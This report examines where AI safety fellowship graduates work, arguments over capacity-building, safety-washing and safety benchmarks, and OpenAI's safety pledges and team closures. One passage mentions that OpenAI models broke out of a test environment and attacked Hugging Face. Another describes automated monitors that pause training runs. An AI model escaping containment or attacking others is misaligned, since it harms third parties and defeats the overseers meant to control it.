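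The published tables mainly show movement between fellowships. About 12 per cent of people had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11 per cent did another afterwards. ERA seems to come earlier in people's careers than MATS, since 20 per cent of ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7 per cent of MATS fellows. Someone on a second fellowship is still in the field but has not yet found a lasting job, so data collected soon after a programme can make its placements look better than they are.

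A reader asked how many of the 647 worked at frontier companies, in which jobs and at which companies. The researcher gave an earlier estimate of 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. The remaining jobs are in capabilities, product and perhaps policy, along with any whose purpose is unclear from a profile. He did not break down the 30 by company or job.

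The MATS survey included company safety staff but merged them with everyone else doing alignment, while the hand-built dataset left them out of its company count. Adding the two figures would not give a total, because they cover different people.

The hand count gives another reason to reject the 55 per cent figure. Even if all 30 people had come from MATS, they would be only 14 per cent of its 218 fellows in the dataset. The true share doing capabilities work could be higher, since people can do such work outside frontier companies and the dataset covers fewer than half of all MATS fellows. The researcher also produced his first results quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work, and he describes them as a rough guide.

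### Other programmes

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of them with their employers. It lists four at GovAI, three at the British AI Security Institute, two at RAND and none at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But ERA chose these people as examples of alumni working to reduce AI risk, so we can't infer from them where the other 170 or more work. The list is also partly out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, although a profile on the same page gives her current job as AI governance at Microsoft.

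The organisers of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on alignment that BlueDot Impact now runs, tried to trace all 342 people they admitted in 2022. They searched online and sent a survey in January 2024. By their count, 18 were already working on AI safety when admitted, and 123 (36 per cent) were doing so roughly full-time two years later. They did not report how many of the 123 worked at companies.

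The organisers tried to estimate how much difference the course had made. Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had not, and the organisers believe that most of them would have been doing something else without the course. By this estimate, the course redirected fewer than one in five of the newcomers, though it may have helped the rest enter the field sooner.

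MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme more directly what they might have done that winter instead. They could give more than one answer, and 24 per cent chose alignment research without a mentor, while 21 per cent chose a job at a technology company outside alignment.

There seems to be no comparable breakdown by employer for ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering for safety research. For GovAI and Pivotal, the hand-built dataset seems to be the only one.

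### Trying to get a company job

The number of trainees at frontier companies also depends on how many the companies will hire. A small follow-up of the MATS extension, which gives selected fellows four more months of research, suggests that in 2024 many more people wanted these jobs than got them. MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who took part from April to July that year, about five months later.

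Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone planning to do so and succeeding. One person did join one, in a technical job outside safety. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, and three had no paid position. Most of those surveyed at the end of the extension worried about whether they were technically ready. Some said top companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

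Each respondent accounts for more than five percentage points, and the data cover only half the group. Still, the result suggests that a low share of trainees at frontier companies may not mean that trainees prefer nonprofits, and that the share could rise quickly if the companies hired more junior people. The one person who joined a frontier company took a job outside safety. If these companies have more openings in general engineering than in safety research, people who are eager to work at one may accept whichever job is available.

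Training gives fellows contacts at the companies, whatever problems they care about. MATS arranged a formal visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Its mentors for autumn 2026 include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as people from nonprofits. These contacts help alignment researchers at least as much as they help people working on the newer problems.

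### Moves that job titles hide

Someone can leave safety work without leaving the company. The respondent who was joining Anthropic to study model organisms gave their new job title as "Member of Technical Staff". An engineer on almost any technical team could have the same title, so a later move to pretraining might not appear on a public profile. People also move from capabilities to safety, as Karnofsky observed, and those moves are equally hard to see from job titles. None of the datasets measures movement in either direction.

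People can also advance capabilities without joining a frontier company. In 2025, former staff of the research group Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a startup that makes reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which AI models practise and receive scores. Frontier companies buy such environments to train more capable models. A count of people employed by frontier companies would leave out Mechanize's staff.

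An argument in November 2025 was partly about how often this happens. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) argued that the field needs more people to start organisations. Kidd, who runs MATS, acknowledged a conflict of interest. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize. He feared that young people encouraged to found a safety organisation would by default end up selling "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments to the big companies.

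Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups from AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka pointed out that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable. He expected many more such startups within a year or two and offered to bet on it.

Kidd's count suggests that few founders turn to capabilities, at least among those he knows about. But the count gives a three-person nonprofit the same weight as a frontier company. If one organisation in a hundred grows into something like Anthropic, it may do more good or harm than all the others combined. The argument therefore depends far more on whether Anthropic counts as a product of the safety field, and whether it does more good than harm, than on the exact number of startups.

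### From companies to government and nonprofits

Some people also leave the companies. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the British government, Daniel Kokotajlo left it for a nonprofit, and Eleos AI Research has also hired from OpenAI.

Some researchers specifically want to work in government. One of them explains in *Reflections on AISI* that he joined the AI Security Institute because it was part of the British government. He thought it had "enormous levers" to create safe and beneficial alternatives to risky actions, and he still believes governments have a critical role in how people develop and use AI. He thinks the range of useful things to do there shrank for a while but has recently grown enormously.

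No published dataset counts moves out of frontier companies, and a snapshot of current jobs can't show them. Someone who spent three years at OpenAI and now works for a regulator appears only as a government employee. To take an invented example, if 10 per cent of trainees worked at frontier companies at any given time, and those who went there stayed for two years of a ten-year career, half of all trainees would work at one at some point. The field could therefore have a lot of contact with the companies even if a snapshot showed few trainees working there.

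Whether such a career helps depends on what the person brings with them when they leave the company. A former employee may know how a company tests its models and where its safeguards are weak, which a regulator would find hard to learn any other way. But they may also still own shares in the company or have adopted its view of the risks. Most of the evidence on resignations and dismissals over safety is about people who were already well known, so it reveals little about ordinary trainees who leave.

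### Coefficient Giving's case for training more people

Much of the money for these programmes comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its capacity-building team, which tries to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It has funded organisations including MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, explained the reasons for this spending in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

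The basic argument is that if a person can quickly persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, the two together will do almost twice as much as the person would have done alone. This holds only if such efforts can change people's career choices.

As evidence, Bergal cites a survey from 2023, in which the team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. Twenty-five per cent named university groups, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 2 per cent named MATS. Bergal warns that the team found respondents partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and that people may have had its grantees in mind because it was running the survey. The answers also mostly reflect influences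 from 2020 to 2022.

The survey is decent evidence that such programmes change careers, but it does not show which employers people end up with. The respondents included staff of AI companies as well as nonprofits, and the published results do not separate the two groups. Bergal also gives the career stories of nine people, chosen as good examples. Two of them now work on safety at frontier companies, Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu at OpenAI. Nanda had come close to taking a finance job, so in his case training and advice seem to have drawn talent away from finance rather than from a charity or a government.

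If people followed Bergal's advice, some would leave the companies. She thinks many recent hires at larger organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation and would do more good that way. Some of the people such an organisation trained would probably still take company jobs.

The argument about capabilities came up separately, in the forum discussion where the commenter from MATS gave the 8:1 ratio. A participant imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, in which a programme trains 1,000 more people for safety work, but only 500 go into safety and the other 500 go into capabilities. The number of capabilities researchers grows by 5 per cent and the number of safety researchers by 50 per cent, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

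The extra capabilities researchers could also shorten the time available, so a better ratio is not enough by itself. Suppose that AGI would otherwise have arrived in ten years, and that 5 per cent more capabilities researchers bring it 5 per cent faster, in about nine and a half years. Safety researchers would then do about 14,300 person-years of work before AGI arrives, compared with 10,000 without the programme. Even under this pessimistic assumption about where its trainees go, the programme has a clear net benefit, provided that the safety work is useful.

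Defenders also think that a few more engineers barely change the pace of AI. The commenter from MATS thought one typical new safety researcher might offset about 100 capabilities researchers, though he also considered 10 a reasonable guess. By either estimate, a programme that sends eight people into safety for every one into capabilities does a great deal of good.

### Objections to the ratio

All of this depends on the safety jobs reducing risk. One participant in the discussion objected that some alignment work makes current models reliable enough to use widely without helping to control much stronger ones. Such work could speed up AI while leaving the main danger in place. Suppose each safety researcher also speeds up capabilities half as much as a capabilities researcher does. Eight safety researchers and one capabilities researcher would then speed up capabilities as much as five capabilities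 researchers, so the ratio of safety to capabilities work would fall from eight to one to eight to five. Any such effect is probably strongest at the companies, where product teams are close by, but the published figures do not show how many of the eight work there.

In his exchange with Kidd, Habryka made the related complaint that working at frontier companies has pressured huge numbers of people to drastically understate how dangerous AI is, and that this has set back public understanding of how hard alignment will be. If he is right, a safety researcher at a company can do harm without speeding up the development of any model. Kidd disagrees, and would like to see more people doing safety work at Anthropic, all else equal, as well as more nonprofits and advocacy groups.

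Earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI contributed, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In another objection, a participant in the discussion argued that if those companies count, capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far. A defender replied that anyone who counts the companies must also give credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would face the same technology less prepared. The defender still found it plausible, though not obvious, that the effect to date has been strongly negative.

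Bergal acknowledges that capacity-building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting ideas or giving power to people who make the field worse, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried's actions as an example of substantial damage. Her best guess is that the good has outweighed the harm, but she says she largely leaves the opposing arguments aside.

The defence is strongest for an average trainee joining a field already crowded with capabilities researchers. It is weaker for the rare person who founds a company, since an average obscures such cases. It also doesn't distinguish between programmes. One critic in the discussion suggested asking whether each programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. A figure such as "80 per cent in AI safety" can't settle this because it includes both.

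### What drew people in

None of these datasets compares people drawn in by a broad agenda with people drawn in by alignment alone. The MATS survey covered alumni's work, and the hand-built dataset relied on profiles, which seldom include people's reasons for taking a job. Most of the people in these datasets also chose their direction before MacAskill published his longer list of causes in October 2025, so even perfect records of where they work could not show the list's effect.

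Some people have argued about trainees' motives, but only about whether trainees worry about AI risk at all. Habryka claimed that by the end of a MATS programme half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected this. Lermen, who had attended two MATS programmes, called it "somewhat true" in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, a series of forum notes. In the more recent programme he had met fellows who seemed never to have thought about the question, but he believed most were very concerned. In a poll he ran there, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered a book on the danger.

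Two commenters on Lermen's note debated, without data, what motivates people who do not care about the risk. One argued that they will take the highest-paying job. The other replied that curiosity and pride in good work also motivate people, and that people with those motives can build useful tools for safety research. The first answered that building more powerful AI satisfies curiosity and pride at least as well. If that is right, a fellow with no view of the risk is more likely to end up in capabilities work than one who came for alignment or AI welfare.

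MATS could probably select for motives and still admit people who are almost as skilled. According to Kidd, it accepted 4.3 per cent of applicants in summer 2025. But applicants who know that a programme tests for concern about AI risk can learn what to say.

Training is covering a wider range of problems, which may eventually make a comparison possible. A commenter under Lermen's note observed that one of the five mentors in a recent MATS track on "agency" worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track on biosecurity and another for people who want to start organisations or build the field. Comparing graduates from before and after such changes would still be difficult, because the companies' hiring and pay have changed over the same period.

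Bergal thinks newcomers today are also less likely to come through effective altruism than before 2023. If so, fewer of them will have considered MacAskill's list before choosing a career.

A better study would ask applicants before their training which problems they most wanted to work on, then track their jobs for several years. It would compare people with similar skills, since a philosopher interested in AI welfare and an engineer interested in alignment get different job offers. If 20 per cent of people interested only in alignment joined frontier companies, and 30 per cent of those with broader interests did, the study would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. MATS has trained only slightly more than 500 people in total, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

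## How can one tell safety work from safety-washing?

When a training programme reports that most of its alumni work on AI safety, the figure's value depends on whether that work is labelled accurately. Some work labelled safety does little beyond making models more useful, and some safety teams have little influence over what their company does. Outsiders can check part of this, though published research is easier to check than a job inside a company.

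### Where the word comes from

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short LessWrong post, took its idea from greenwashing. Scholl's example was the oil company Chevron, which owned a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, spent little on maintaining it, and reportedly spent many millions on television advertisements about it. He thought something similar had begun in AI. A new company wanted to train models to use every API in the world (an API lets one program operate another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good. One reader remembered hearing "safety-washing" among people in AI ethics in 2018, so the word is probably older than the post.

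Six months later, Vaintrob (2023) made much the same point in *Beware safety-washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post she drafted before seeing Scholl's. By her definition, a company that misleads people into thinking safety is a big priority is safety-washing too. For example, it might choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, or start a safety team, feature it in the media and give it little power. Vaintrob worried that people would unknowingly go to work for harmful companies, and that a company already credited for safety would have less reason to earn that credit.

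She also pointed to "ethics washing", an older complaint about companies that endorse AI ethics without acting on it. Critics of the practice also used terms such as "ethics theatre" for making a big show of ethics work and "ethics shopping" for picking whichever guidelines are easiest to adopt.

A reader of Vaintrob's post pointed out a weakness in the comparison with greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against people who prefer a different one. The reader gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and works on the harms of existing systems, and who could be accused of safety-washing despite making AI safer. Vaintrob agreed that she did not want more bludgeons, but she thought motives mattered. She distinguished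 someone who works on sexism in models because sexism is bad from someone who does so because the public wants "safety" and preventing extinction looks too hard.

People who work from a long list of AI problems can also be accused of safety-washing by people with a shorter list. They can partly address this by naming the problem they work on. Others can check a claim like "I work on AI welfare", and it doesn't rely on the reputation of alignment research.

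More recent writers have also applied the word to governments. A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, criticizes the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit for giving safety a single paragraph, under the heading of "trust and safety". A commenter replied that the safety community should examine itself first, since many of its influential members have money in AI companies or friends who work there.

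### Three separate complaints

A researcher may present a result as progress on safety when it only reflects more capable models. An employer may advertise a job as safety work when it mostly involves improving products. And even if a company's safety staff do excellent work, the company may gain trust because it employs them.

Evidence for one of these complaints is little evidence for or against the others. A university with no products can publish a mislabelled research result. The complaint about trust gets stronger as the staff get better, because a famous and honest researcher lends a company more credibility than a mediocre one. None of the three complaints requires anyone to lie. Scholl thought that some hotels put up signs about reusing towels because they sincerely cared, and that the signs probably helped the environment a little.

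### Measuring whether a result is about safety

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that safety researchers report both how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capabilities, which the paper calls "capabilities externalities". A method would count as safety progress if it improved the balance between the two. Its supporters also designed a questionnaire for researchers to attach to any paper that claims to reduce existential risk. A sceptic commenting on Scholl's post compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before the deadline, and warned that researchers can find a story about how nearly any AI paper helps. A defender answered that a written story at least gives critics something specific to attack.

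In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured whether a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property, merely reflects how capable the model is.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of those tests along which the models differ most (the "first principal component"). It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's position along it is its capabilities score.
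3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings match. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that the most capable model comes last on safety.

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

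| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising models on tasks that are hard to check | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
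| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general capabilities closely. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how easily a capabilities result can be presented as a safety result. It uses short questions, each with an accompanying text. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a biased model falls back on a stereotype. In the other half it does, so the model mostly has to read carefully. Scores on the ambiguous half have a correlation of −0.37 with capabilities, compared with 0.77 for the other half. The test's designers included the second half only as a contrast,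 but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. For a single answer with stated confidence c, when answers at that confidence are right a share p of the time, the expected score is

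(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, so the first part is zero for both. But their full Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and the second model looks much better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with the calibration part alone.

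They suggest that mislabelling happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be safety work. The last reason matters for jobs, because it means that being on a safety team is poor evidence of what a person does there.

### When safety improves along with capability

Fewer false answers are a benefit, whatever produced them. If a bigger model gives bad medical advice less often, some risk has gone down, and it may seem odd to call that safety-washing.

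Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should put their scarce effort into problems that remain as models improve. They do not deny the benefit when better models shrink a safety problem, but argue that capabilities researchers will solve such problems anyway. They add that a bigger model also contains more information about making weapons, so overall risk may rise even as most safety scores improve.

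In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' own summary of their paper, a reader objected that the correlation between capabilities and safety scores might reflect the success of earlier safety work, because more capable models are usually newer and their developers have had more safety research to draw on. Someone could also deliberately lower the correlation by choosing models with many safeguards for the sample. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not show cause and effect and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist.

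The summary describes the ideal safety technique as one that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that they keep improving together. After such a success, the benchmark would correlate highly with capability and look like a tool for safety-washing. The test can therefore show that a problem no longer needs safety researchers without showing that those who worked on it earlier mislabelled their work.

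Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case, and Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both treat its value as disputed. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 and defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks a safety community that avoided everything useful would also avoid engineering it will eventually need. But he also rejects a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

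The comments under his post include a rare attempt to quantify the harm. A critic guessed that ChatGPT, which owed much of its quality to the method, had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Total investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the increase was 2 to 5 per cent, and a reply estimated that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money sped up AGI three to five times as much as other spending on AI, which would raise the estimate to roughly three to ten weeks. Both sides were guessing, but they agreed that the method had done some harm and disagreed about how much and about what the world got in return.

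Whether research advances alignment more than capabilities may also be the wrong test. *A note about differential technological development* argues against defending research on this ground. In its example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI would have arrived in 30 years, a result that shortens this to 24 leaves too little time to finish any of the four, even if it also helps with the other 900 person-years. A commenter added that the balance between alignment and capabilities is so hard to calculate that motivated people can always conclude in favour of their own work.

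### What later studies add

Newer work supports the idea that safety scores and capability can overlap, but it makes single correlations look unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say whether each is unsafe. About 53 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure. Five of 21 real models scored lower.

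On the same benchmark, the main measure had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly classified had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. Anyone who wants to call a benchmark safety-washing, or to defend it, can probably find a measure and a small group of models that support their view.

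Correlations with capability also change over time. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models in 2024, but Ren's team predicted that it might later improve with capability. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found this in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic, with 1.46 to Flash's 1.53. So someone hired to reduce sycophancy in 2024 was working on a problem that scale was making worse, but two years later it is harder to tell whether the same job is safety work or safety-washing.

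The field has no general rule for how safety changes with scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that some safety properties improve with scale, some worsen, and many stay flat or give mixed results, often depending on the method. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. This kind of result counts as safety work under either definition.

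Benchmarks are less useful for judging work inside companies. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. Many did not know whether anyone used theirs, and those in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety depends on who uses a system and where, which a fixed list of questions can't capture. Outsiders have to judge a company's safety work by what the company promised and what it then did.

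### OpenAI's 20 per cent

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers at a company need computing power more than any other resource, and it is also what product teams most want, so the pledge looked like proof that OpenAI was serious.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen sources who said the team never received the promised 20 per cent. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and that the team never came close to receiving that share. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

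OpenAI gives a different account. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was doing so, and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. NDTV reported that Sam Altman repeated this in public. If the company counts security, testing and content filters as safety work, it could meet the target without giving alignment researchers any more computing power.

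The wording made the pledge nearly impossible to check. According to Quartz, one of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, notes that the announcement does not define how to measure computing power or who would verify the result. The word "secured" also allowed a much smaller commitment than a reader in 2023 would likely have understood. If, to use invented numbers, the company had secured 100 units when it made the pledge and then used 1,500 over the next four years, 20 per cent of the secured amount would be 20 units, or about 1.3 per cent of what it used.

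The reports about refused requests are still strong evidence that OpenAI did not treat the team as its announcement implied it would. They come from unnamed people, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, publicly criticised the company's priorities when he left.

### Safety teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months after forming it, and folded the team's work into other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. It later dissolved its AGI Readiness team too.

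In February 2026 OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment. Reports disagree about the team's purpose. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company created it in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and moved its seven employees to other teams. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's description of the team's work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The same outlet also described it as a team for communicating the mission to the public and to employees. OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the staff.

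If Mission Alignment was mainly a communications team, OpenAI lost little safety research by closing it. In that case, anyone counting the company's "alignment" teams by name in 2025 would also have overestimated how much alignment research it did.

The most disputed case is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

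TNW makes a fair case for the new arrangement. A central risk team can become the place where a company files its warnings and forgets them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems earlier. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together, and outsiders have a harder time finding out who decided that a model was safe enough. Closing a team therefore doesn't by itself settle whether a company is safety-washing, but it is a reason to ask whether the same people still do the work, whether they have as much computing power as before, and whether they can still stop anything.

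### Rules that a company can rewrite

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. The second version, published in April 2025, includes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment. The argument for this clause is that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on, but the clause also makes the strength of OpenAI's promise depend on its least careful competitor.

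Even people inside a company can find it hard to keep track of its safety promises. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* described safety procedures there as heavily compartmentalised and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The framework did lead to action in August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which it had committed to pausing development. It paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. New safeguards would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of parts of its training.

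This is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does, because keeping the promise was expensive. But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure to act because its models had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though it said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack. OpenAI also made the rating itself and chose what to publish about it. If a company keeps a promise only under scrutiny, the promise is still worth having, but the scrutiny is part of the reason it was kept.

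Changes in wording are much weaker evidence. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. The Superalignment team had not received its processors while the word was in the statement, and the pause still happened after the company removed it.

### Do safety staff make people trust a company?

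Many critics assume that an AI company gains trust among recruits, voters or lawmakers when it hires a well-known safety researcher, runs a fellowship or wins an outside endorsement. No published study seems to have tested this, and the existing evidence is indirect.

Vaintrob cites a survey by the marketing firm C.O.nxt in which claims about animal welfare or "natural" production made more than half of consumers keener to buy meat, dairy or eggs. The result may not apply to researchers choosing an employer, because they can spend weeks asking around, while shoppers decide in seconds.

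In their letter, the senators used OpenAI's pledge to demand answers after safety staff had left and complained. The pledge gave the company's critics a standard to hold it to. It may also have reassured lawmakers during the previous year, but that can't be inferred from the letter.

The effect is most plausible for potential recruits. A company can reassure the public with simpler things than research on misaligned superintelligence, which many people find strange. Skilled engineers who worry about extinction are harder to impress and more valuable to the company. A reader of Vaintrob's post thought that people concerned about AI risk had been "far too placated" by the safety teams at large AI companies. Another reader, commenting on Scholl's post, admitted leaving a well-paid job for AI policy work in the European Parliament because it looked like a contribution to safety, with only a weak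 idea of how it would help. This is one person's account and concerns a parliament rather than a company, but it shows that someone can change careers because a job appears to be safety work.

It would not be difficult to test whether safety staff lend companies legitimacy. Researchers could describe the same company to two groups of machine learning students, mention its safety team to only one group, and ask everyone how willing they would be to work there on safety and on products. If hearing about the safety team made students more willing to take product jobs, that would support the critics' fear. Until someone does this, the claim is reasonable but untested, and so is Carlsmith's hope that publishing his doubts would stop people from reading his move as an endorsement.

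### Questions to ask about a single job

A person with a job offer does not need to settle any of this for the whole company. The table lists questions about the job itself and the answers that should reassure or worry an applicant.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can this job block? | A written rule lets the team stop a release or a training run | The team advises, and product managers decide |
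| Whom does it report to? | Someone whose success does not depend on launch dates or sales | The head of the product it is meant to check |
| What does it publish? | Methods and unwelcome findings, within about a year | Only results that flatter the company's models |
| What resources does it have now? | A budget and computing power already in use | A share promised for later |
| Would a stronger model solve the problem anyway? | Probably not, or it would make it worse | Yes, and the work mostly makes the model more popular |
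| What did the last person in the job do all day? | Roughly what the advertisement describes | Mostly product work |

The question about blocking is the most informative, because using the power to stop something costs the company money. The procedures OpenAI announced in August 2026 are a good example of what to look for. Automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and those teams must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An applicant can ask how often runs have been paused and whether anyone overruled a pause.

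No job needs to pass every test. A security engineer who protects a model from thieves may never publish anything, and shouldn't. An alignment researcher usually can't block a release but should be able to publish. Someone who writes a model's specification may need the company's approval to discuss it, as Carlsmith does, so a better test is whether their changes to the text change the model's training. Policy jobs are the hardest to judge because their product is often a private conversation with an official. The applicant should ask to see positions the company has taken against its commercial interest.

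Reporting lines also need careful reading. After the Preparedness dispute, OpenAI's risk leads reported to a head of safety but the work sat inside other teams, so the company could truthfully cite the first fact and its critics the second. An applicant should ask who decides when the head of safety and the head of a product disagree, and ask for the most recent case in which the head of safety won.

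The Superalignment team would have done well on most of these questions in the summer of 2023. It had a clear problem that stronger models would not obviously solve, leaders with high standing in the company, and freedom to publish. It would have failed on resources, because most of its computing power had been promised but not yet delivered. An applicant might have foreseen the trouble by asking how many processors the team was using that month rather than how many it was going to get.

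The answers also go out of date quickly. Superalignment lasted ten months, Mission Alignment lasted about seventeen, and the last head of Preparedness held that job for around five months. Someone who joins a safety team at a frontier company should expect a reorganisation within a year or two and ask the same questions again when it happens.

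## Do safety-minded employees stay independent and change what companies do?

Reorganisations would matter less if safety-minded employees could change a company's decisions from any team. People who favour working at AI companies think they often can. Employees can study a model before outsiders have access to it, and some have a say in whether the company releases it. They can agree on norms with staff at rival companies. They may also see a danger first and warn others.

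Sceptics doubt that employees stay independent enough to use these advantages. Companies decide whom to hire and promote, and the people who disagree most strongly tend to leave or never apply. Those who stay usually own shares that could lose value if the company slows down. They have also agreed to keep secrets, and they spend their days with colleagues who think the work is worth doing.

Most of the documented episodes come from OpenAI, so they may be a poor guide to companies whose disputes stay private.

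### OpenAI's political money

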